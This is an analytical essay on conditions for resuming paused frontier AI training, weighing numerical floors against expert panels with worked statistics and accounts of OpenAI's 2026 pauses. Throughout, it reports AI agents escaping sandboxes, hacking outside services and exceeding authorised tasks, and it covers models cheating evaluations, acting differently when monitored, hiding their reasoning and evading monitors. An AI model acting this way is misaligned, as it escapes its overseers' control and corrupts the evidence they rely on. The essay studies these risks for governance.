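# Tests for resuming frontier AI training that combine numerical floors with expert determinations

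## What a test for resuming AI training has to decide

A frontier training pause is a temporary halt to the training of the most capable AI models. Developers first train such a model on very large amounts of text and other data, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. RL now often lets the model run code and use software tools, so a model can do harm during training, before anyone decides whether to release it. A pause may cover all of this work or only part of it, such as the largest runs or any run that can reach the internet.

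A company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. A government could order a pause by law, though President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Countries could also agree to a pause by treaty. Proposed treaties, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, tend to cap the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap slows progress but doesn't stop it, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms.

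Most writing about pauses deals with the restrictions and leaves the ending for later, as Finke (2026) complains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke adds that some people see the lack of consensus about the ending as a barrier to any agreement. A state that gives up the economic gains from more capable AI will want to know what conditions would end the pause, and it may not be free to leave. If a treaty has no provision for ending or withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. By contrast, nobody holds a company to its own pause. Unless the company has written down an exit rule beforehand, its managers decide when training resumes, and they have competitors to consider.

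A resumption test is the set of conditions a developer must meet before it may restart paused training. A test may contain a numerical floor, a measured result that the developer must reach before anyone can consider resuming. A floor is hard if nobody may waive it in an individual case. A test may also require an expert determination, a formal finding by a named body of experts on a question set in advance. A hybrid test requires both. The experts will often work from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

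A resumption test can wrongly allow training to restart when it is not safe enough (a false resumption) or wrongly keep it paused when it is safe enough (a false hold). The harm from a false resumption may be sudden, and much of it may fall on people who had no say in the decision. The harm from a false hold is mostly lost benefits, which are hard to point to and easy to discount. Some of that harm is to safety, since researchers learn how models misbehave partly by training and running them. As long as the evidence about a model stays uncertain, a stricter test will generally prevent some false resumptions but cause more false holds.

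A test for resuming training should not rely on a number alone, partly because people will work to meet the number itself. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition a treaty names, regardless of its intent. The paper also describes a trial in which a good result was misleading even though no one acted in bad faith. Well-paid testers spent a total of about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them managed it on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the system to the public as a challenge, and within five days several people had broken all ten. The system would have passed a floor of "no tester defeats all ten cases" in the first trial, but the public challenge showed that passing was little evidence of its security.

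A panel that isn't bound by a numerical threshold can consider such things, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it applied a standard or adjusted the standard to suit the case. They may also reasonably disagree with its judgment. A government might worry more than the panel does about mass unemployment and less about AI systems escaping control, or it might be more or less cautious overall. Finke thinks states would see a council with that much discretion as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to sign up to it.

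### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the fullest account of what the company then stopped. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each affected workload to decide which could safely resume. Separately, it halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when the post appeared.

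The Hugging Face break-in was one reason. Another was that OpenAI had determined on August 7 that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Once a model reaches that level, the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026.

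Before ending the hold on the largest run, OpenAI wanted to use smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how the model behaved, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight.) It did not say how much more evidence would be enough, and none of the figures in its post is a level that a model had to reach before training could restart. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. That rule sensibly puts the burden of proof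 on whoever wants to continue, but it governs only when to stop.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she thinks pacing depends on developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to, and has little to do with a fixed delay. This seems right as far as it goes, but whether two weeks was enough depends on how high the bar was, which outsiders could not see.

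By September, an OpenAI research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. On Friday, September 25, the company also disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had done more than anyone had asked while searching US government websites. Hours later it halted training of its latest models. Condon reported that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

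That condition has only a few of the parts of an expert determination. It doesn't specify which safeguards are needed or how well they must work, and the "we" who must be confident is the company that wants to train. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, partly fills this gap. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could yet match their rigour. The company said it was working on a framework to codify such practices.

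Training resumed on October 1, less than a week after news of the pause, but the public did not hear about it until October 23. OpenAI said it had tightened security, barred internet access, and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The exercise also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, which suggests the testing was serious. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the restart covered both RL training and internal use of the most advanced models. Neither the stated condition for resuming nor the reported evidence included a pass mark, so a reader of the announcement cannot tell what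 result would have kept training on hold. Finding and fixing flaws is good evidence that the system is better than it was, but weaker evidence about how many flaws remain.

The September escape suggests that the return to training in August was a false resumption, but the case is not clear. OpenAI said that it had contained the incident, the access was limited, and the company had kept its largest run on hold after the two weeks were up. One could call the escape an acceptable failure in a system that nobody had promised would be perfect. The question can't be settled without a bar fixed beforehand, which is perhaps the most practical argument for writing one down. OpenAI also reported that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause had presumably delayed safety and alignment work too, since OpenAI put that work at the front of the queue for its rebuilt environments.

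Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to refuse the restart. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organisations. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed its systems in 2026, in a pilot separate from the restart. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that they had not verified the fixes as of late October.

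During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Reuters also relayed Wall Street Journal reporting that described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This decision was about release, not training, but it shows a company holding back a product after poor test results. The standard was again the company's own, and so was the judgment that the model had missed it.

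### Finke's conditions for ending an international agreement

A treaty needs an exit rule that rivals can accept, so one party's confidence in itself is not enough. Finke considers what such a rule might look like for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The paper assumes that the NATO states and China have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. In this scenario, the parties comply mostly because a violation would damage their reputations.

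Finke calls any condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition. A termination condition, which ends the agreement for good, is a special case, since raising the cap far enough has the same effect. Finke has in mind a series of gradual increases, so the parties can apply a resumption test repeatedly, each time to a somewhat larger step, rather than make one large decision.

The paper judges conditions by four desiderata:

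- **Accuracy:** the condition should capture whether the risks have really come down, even when companies are trying to satisfy it cheaply or somebody else is trying to keep the agreement in place.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell when the condition holds, on evidence that all the signatories trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about the risks or the benefits should have a plausible way out, or it may simply cheat.
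- **Precedent:** states will have more confidence in a mechanism that has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke tentatively ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke bases this ranking on the assumption that governments take AI risk about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from AI. Finke then grades seven kinds of condition.

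| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
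| Deference to a later specification | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

In the table, "global project" means a single, internationally monitored effort that would replace competing companies. "Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's readiness for problems such as cyberattacks and job losses. To judge preparedness, the signatories might appoint an expert council and ask it either to estimate the overall risk of catastrophe or, more narrowly, to decide whether researchers have solved particular problems listed in the treaty. "Deference" means signing the restrictions now and writing the exit condition later, so two of its grades are blank.

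No condition in the table scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Preparedness is the only one with high accuracy, and its verifiability is medium. Finke expects this, since progress in research and in society's resilience is hard to establish unambiguously. This tension makes a hybrid test attractive, because the parties can verify the number and the experts can assess whether it still reflects the risk.

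The grades are one author's qualitative judgments and should not carry too much weight. Finke grades precedent for an agreement with no relaxation condition as medium in the table but low in the discussion. The medium accuracy grade for an absence of incidents also looks generous. Finke concedes that a quiet period under restrictions may reveal little about what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

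Past treaties offer limited guidance for a resumption test. Finke surveys eight, or nine if the Montreal Protocol is counted separately from its parent ozone convention, and none sets out criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. They mainly provide for a state that wants to leave early. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty ran for 15 years and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of around 14 years, after which any signatory could end the agreement within two years by giving notice, without having to give a reason. Many of the other parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal. A resumption test for AI training that requires a stated finding that the danger has fallen far enough would therefore be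 rather new in treaty practice.

Finke recommends deferring the choice of relaxation conditions. The restrictions apply from the start, and during the first five years the parties set up an organisation that proposes the conditions. These must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic societal developments. The parties must then accept the conditions, because a new organisation deciding alone might make them too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two more years or terminate it. A state may withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that signatories have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

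Deferring is sensible in that nobody in 2026 can say with much confidence what adequate preparedness will look like in 2031, but it leaves the outcome vulnerable to deadlock. Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", and an extension requires the parties to agree. Read literally, this means that if they cannot agree, the treaty expires and the restrictions end, however high the risk is. A country that wanted to resume training could bring this about by refusing to extend the agreement. If the restrictions instead continued until the parties accepted a condition, a country that wanted to prolong the hold could refuse every condition proposed. The default therefore determines whether failed negotiations lead to false resumptions or false holds, and it may matter more than the wording of the conditions.

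### A running example

This section analyzes a simple hypothetical test with illustrative figures. A treaty has halted all training above a certain size. Training may resume only if the model's unsafe-action rate in testing is below 1 in 10,000 and a panel of experts approves.

An unsafe action is any step outside what the testers authorised, such as opening an internet connection from an environment meant to be offline. The rate is the share of test tasks in which the model takes at least one such step. A developer that ran a million test tasks would need fewer than 100 with an unsafe action. Training resumes only if the rate is low enough and the panel approves. Compared with using the number alone, adding the panel can reduce false resumptions but not increase them, though any refusal might be a false hold.

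The rule leaves a lot open. If the rate is 1.1 in 10,000 and the panel may still approve because it is convinced that a faulty test explains the excess, the panel has an override, a power to depart from the result the number alone would give, and the floor is no longer hard. If the rate is 0.2 in 10,000 and the panel still says no, the treaty does not require it to give reasons or specify what would change its mind. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also an absolute baseline, a fixed limit that does not depend on how existing models perform. The negotiators could instead have required an improvement on those models. The rule also does not specify who runs the tests. If the developer does, the panel may approve a number that it has not checked, much as METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI's word about the patches in October.

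## Numerical floors: necessary but not sufficient

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees the outcome. A numerical floor is a necessary condition for resuming training: in the running example, meeting the limit of 1 in 10,000 only makes a model eligible for the panel's approval. ("Floor" refers to the minimum standard of safety, so a model can meet a floor by scoring below a figure.)

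People writing about AI policy tend to call any such number a threshold, although the numbers serve different purposes. Some are triggers for a closer look at any model that reaches them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and places extra duties on its developer. The model may still turn out to be harmless. Other thresholds are sufficient tests, which entitle anyone who reaches them to go ahead. Most school exams work like this, since a student who gets the pass mark passes even if the teachers have doubts.

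British nuclear regulation combines a floor with something close to a sufficient test. As Koessler and colleagues report, the regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In the hundredfold range between those figures, the regulator does not decide on the numbers alone.

Negotiators should write down whether meeting the number is enough to restart training or is only one requirement. Otherwise, a developer may spend a year getting its model under 1 in 10,000, believing that this entitles it to restart. If the panel then refuses, the developer will regard the refusal as a broken promise, and its government may too.

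A floor limits what the panel may approve but never obliges it to approve anything. This shields the panel from some pressure, because its members can tell a minister or a chief executive that they have no power to approve a model that missed the floor. Developers get no matching protection, because the panel can still reject a model that meets the floor. They would probably prefer a test that guaranteed approval to any model that met the floor, since they would know exactly what they had to do, but such a test is safe only if the number captures everything that matters.

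Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, should not be the sole basis of a strict rule until estimates of AI risk improve. For instance, a company might decide that its system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a few percentage points. The researchers thought such limits were more principled than limits on what a model can do, and that fixing them in advance would discourage motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But they considered the estimates highly unreliable and thought a company whose plans depended on a low estimate would have an incentive to produce one. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly by helping companies decide which capabilities should require more safeguards.

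Read strictly, this also counts against a hard floor on estimated risk, because missing the floor settles the matter. Still, a hard floor is easier to defend than a sufficient test. If the risk estimate is too low, the model meets the floor, but the panel may still notice the problem. If the estimate is too high, the model stays paused and nobody may overrule the number. An unreliable floor therefore mainly keeps safe models paused, whereas an unreliable sufficient test also lets training resume on unsafe ones.

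*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found that experts were also wary of relying on one number. In autumn 2024, 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The proposal of a single threshold for unacceptable risk averaged −0.67. The most popular statement, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The experts seemed to care less about whether thresholds were numerical, since 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that they should be figures or ranges of figures, the largest neutral share for any statement. They were unusually divided on whether capability thresholds should determine when development pauses.

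These results are suggestive at best. About 70% of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The experts also answered long before the pauses of 2026, and the survey defined a threshold as the point at which a developer needs more safeguards, not the point at which it may restart training.

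### Requiring both a number and a panel

Suppose that half of the systems that developers put forward for resumption are unsafe. Of the unsafe systems, 20% meet the floor anyway, perhaps because the test tasks didn't expose their particular fault. Of the safe ones, 90% meet it. The panel, if it saw every candidate, would approve 20% of the unsafe systems and 85% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, but they describe two fairly good tests. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an unsafe system that has slipped past the floor is no likelier than any other unsafe system to slip past the panel. With 400 candidates, 200 of them unsafe, the results are:

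| Rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Unsafe share of approvals | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor alone | 40 | 180 | 18% | 20 |
| Panel alone | 40 | 170 | 19% | 30 |
| Floor and panel | 8 | 153 | 5% | 47 |

The bottom row applies the panel's rates to the systems that met the floor: 20% of 40 is 8, and 85% of 180 is 153. Equivalently, each test multiplies the odds that a system is safe, which start at 1 to 1. A safe system is 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to meet the floor (90% against 20%) and 4.25 times as likely to get the panel's approval. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 19 to 1 that a system that passes both tests is safe.

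Adding the panel to the floor raises the share of safe systems held back from 10% to 23.5%. It prevents 32 false resumptions and causes 27 extra false holds. On these figures, the panel is worth having unless a false hold does at least about 1.2 times as much harm as a false resumption, and few people worried enough to pause training would accept that it does.

That conclusion depends heavily on what share of candidates are unsafe to begin with, and nobody has a reliable figure for frontier models. If only 10% are unsafe, adding the panel prevents about 6 false resumptions per 400 candidates and causes about 49 extra false holds, so a false resumption would have to be nearly eight times as bad as a false hold to justify the panel. This may well be true if the harm is a catastrophe, but someone has to argue for it. If 90% of candidates are unsafe, 32% of the systems that pass both tests will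 still be unsafe.

The panel's independence also matters, because a panel that relied on the developer's test data would tend to repeat the test's mistakes and would stop fewer unsafe systems than the table suggests.

The arithmetic also assumes that each system gets one attempt. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of meeting the floor by luck, and the developer can retest it with fresh tasks, five attempts give it a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or count all of them together.

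### How much testing a floor of 1 in 10,000 takes

A model with an underlying rate of one unsafe action per 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one. A measured rate of zero over 1,000 tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model meets a floor of one unsafe action per 10,000 tasks.

To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the clean run has to be long enough that luck becomes an implausible explanation. If a model's underlying rate is *p*, it gets through *n* independent tasks without an unsafe action with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that probability falls to 5% when

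*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 tasks without a failure therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. (The number of tasks needed is roughly 3 divided by the target rate.) A model at or above the limit would complete that many tasks without a failure at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model meets the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test. If one task fails, the developer needs about 47,000 tasks to support the same claim, and if two fail, about 63,000.

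The running example sets a weaker requirement, since it allows up to 99 failures in a million tasks. A developer could have at most 83 to show with 95% confidence that the underlying failure rate meets the floor.

This method can't verify much stricter floors. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance that allows no more than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. To support this figure with a clean record, manufacturers would need 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years in the air for a single aircraft, so they have to rely on analysis of the design.

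An AI developer with automated tests can easily run 30,000 tasks, but making them independent is much harder. Testers often write a few hundred scenarios and generate variations on each. Suppose they write 300 scenarios with 100 variations apiece. If the model treats every variation on a scenario alike, the 30,000 tasks amount to 300 trials, and a run with no failures supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Even if the correlation within each scenario is a mild 0.1, the usual correction from survey statistics divides the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 trials, enough for a run with no failures to support a rate below roughly 1 in 900.

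Running many tasks in the same test environment causes a similar problem. The environment either has a configuration error like the one OpenAI's model exploited in September or it does not, so thousands of tasks run there count as only one trial for that kind of error.

A large sample also can't make up for unrepresentative tasks. For example, developers use AI monitors to review another AI agent's actions and flag harmful ones. Real examples of harmful activity are scarce before a model's release, so developers test these monitors on fabricated attacks. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. If a treaty required a miss rate below 1%, this monitor could pass or fail depending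 on who produced the attacks. Repeating either test 30,000 times would measure its miss rate more precisely but wouldn't show which rate applies in real use.

### Which measures can carry a floor

A measure with a numerical floor should improve when the developer makes its system safer, and be hard to improve in any other way. It should also avoid saturation, the point at which nearly every model gets top marks and the score no longer separates safer models from less safe ones. It should still work on a model that can tell when it is being tested.

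Inspectors can measure training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Developers can forecast it before a run starts, and a model can't change it by recognising a test. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommended it only as an initial filter, because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, 25 of the 45 participants raised this problem and 14 said that compute figures quickly go out of date. A more basic problem for a resumption test is that the compute a run needs doesn't fall while its developer works on safety, so a compute figure can define which runs a pause covers but can't show that one of them has become fit to restart.

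The same is true of most measures of capability. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement as too permissive and impossible to measure. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that a model's time horizon exceeds two months. (The time horizon, a measure METR developed, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.) This would be a much clearer trigger than OpenAI's, but it could not be used to decide when to restart, since fixing the safeguards would not shorten the model's time horizon.

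Error rates, such as the unsafe-action rate in the running example, suit a floor better because safer models should score lower. A developer can still cheat by training on the test tasks or by arguing for a narrow definition of "unsafe". Once every model scores zero, testers need harder tasks and someone has to revise the floor.

Testers also count only the unsafe actions they detect. If their monitor misses 23% of them, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 implies a true rate of 1.3 in 10,000. For this reason, AISI treats its figures on how often models cheat in evaluations as lower bounds. Even an accurate rate leaves the panel to judge severity. In one AISI cyber test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.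 A simple error rate would record this as one failure, the same as a trivial breach of the rules.

The measured rate could be misleading if a model recognises tests. Suppose a model takes an unsafe action in 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 95% of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 1 in 20,000, well within the limit, and more testing would only increase false confidence in that rate. There is some evidence for this worry. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. However, noticing a monitor isn't quite the same as recognising a test, and the reported finding can't be used to estimate a figure like the 95%.

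Red-team results come from people paid to defeat a system's safeguards. A floor based on these results can require that testers need at least a set number of hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, shows that this measure can track real progress. The time AISI's testers needed rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although they still found some way past every system's safeguards.

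But the hours a jailbreak takes depend on who is attacking and what tools they have, as the public challenge Finke describes showed. A developer can also patch the particular attacks testers tend to use. Jailbreak times mostly concern misuse by customers, whereas a pause in training may be more about what the model does on its own. A floor for resuming would need red-teamers who try to get the model itself to break out of its environment.

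Monitorability may be the most promising candidate, but it also has the most worrying recent evidence. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Much of that evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper from OpenAI, offers a metric and a set of tests. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and the frontier models in the study were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought tended to make monitoring easier.

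In December 2026 AISI reported that this was getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes among the models tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

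In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. Counting those refusals, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A floor set at 20% would give opposite answers for the two figures, and which figure to use depends on whether one trusts the refusals to hold up in real use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

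A monitorability floor has an unusual advantage over most safety scores, which saturate as models improve. It seems to get harder to meet, so it would put pressure on developers just when they might otherwise run into problems. They could respond by training models to reason openly, which is desirable, or by gaming the floor. If training penalises a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model may learn to hide that reasoning while behaving as before. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists accidental pressure of this kind among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline, along with penalties for long chains of thought and new designs that have no chain of thought.

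The tests are new. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, another LessWrong post, questions how far anyone can rely on these monitors to catch everything that matters, even though OpenAI already uses them in training Astra. A model can also be easy to monitor and still behave badly, so monitorability is best used alongside an error rate. The error rate measures how the model behaves, and monitorability indicates how much of that behaviour the testers are likely to have seen.

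### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed, applies some of these ideas to the whole industry. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, perplexity and other evaluations would help locate the thresholds, and the test for passing the first would focus on monitorability.

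Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For a text of *N* tokens, the words and word fragments that models work with, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that always hesitated between ten equally likely tokens would score 10, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own scores. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that they are logarithms of perplexity on OpenAI's internal source code, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99. Outsiders don't have that code, so they can't check the scores.

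Perplexity is a reasonable trigger but would make a poor floor. It tracks the underlying model's capability, and making a model better or worse at predicting text doesn't make it safer. OpenAI's design separates these two roles. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis on the site ai-today.org, notes that finding the cutoff and deciding whether a developer has passed the monitoring check are separate judgments.

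Even as a trigger, perplexity is seriously limited because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It does not measure anything that happens afterwards, including reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so a perplexity threshold would hardly have distinguished them. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning in both of its 2026 pauses, which means a developer could resume the training that had caused concern without changing the model's perplexity score.

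In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity fails to capture. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that we can assume it does, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

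Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, welcomed the proposal but warned that developers could game perplexity, and that Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once. Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because companies can game ordinary benchmarks. But a cap would give companies a reason to raise their measured perplexity, whereas until now they have had every reason to keep it low. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Perplexity's good record from the years when nobody had a reason to inflate it is therefore little assurance that it would be reliable under a cap.

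The proposal leaves most practical questions open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal adds that it has no timetable and no role for governments. The proposal also sets no pass mark for monitorability, and the AISI sandbox figures show how much could depend on details such as whether refusals count. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a brief commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. This goes a little far, because a duty to show safeguards would constrain developers once somebody had set the thresholds and specified the evidence required, though nobody has done so yet.

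On the same day, according to Faisal, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company would delay pretraining its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer. A minimum delay is a kind of floor, and outsiders could in principle verify it, but six weeks will pass whether or not the safety work succeeds. OpenAI's requirement addresses safety more directly because it concerns the safeguards themselves. As worded, it is only a necessary condition, since developers must show sufficient safeguards but the principle does not entitle them to proceed once they have. However, the proposal names nobody else who could refuse, so a company that judged its own safeguards sufficient would proceed, and the necessary condition would in practice become a sufficient one.

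## What the expert determination adds

Requiring an expert determination gives a panel other than the developer the power to refuse to let training resume. The panel can also judge how far to trust the score, which the developer can't settle by running more of the same tasks.

The test may not have measured the right thing. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the results might be weaker than they looked because the model could tell it was being tested. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that more remained undiscovered. A panel with these doubts could reasonably discount a good score, even if the testers had calculated it correctly.

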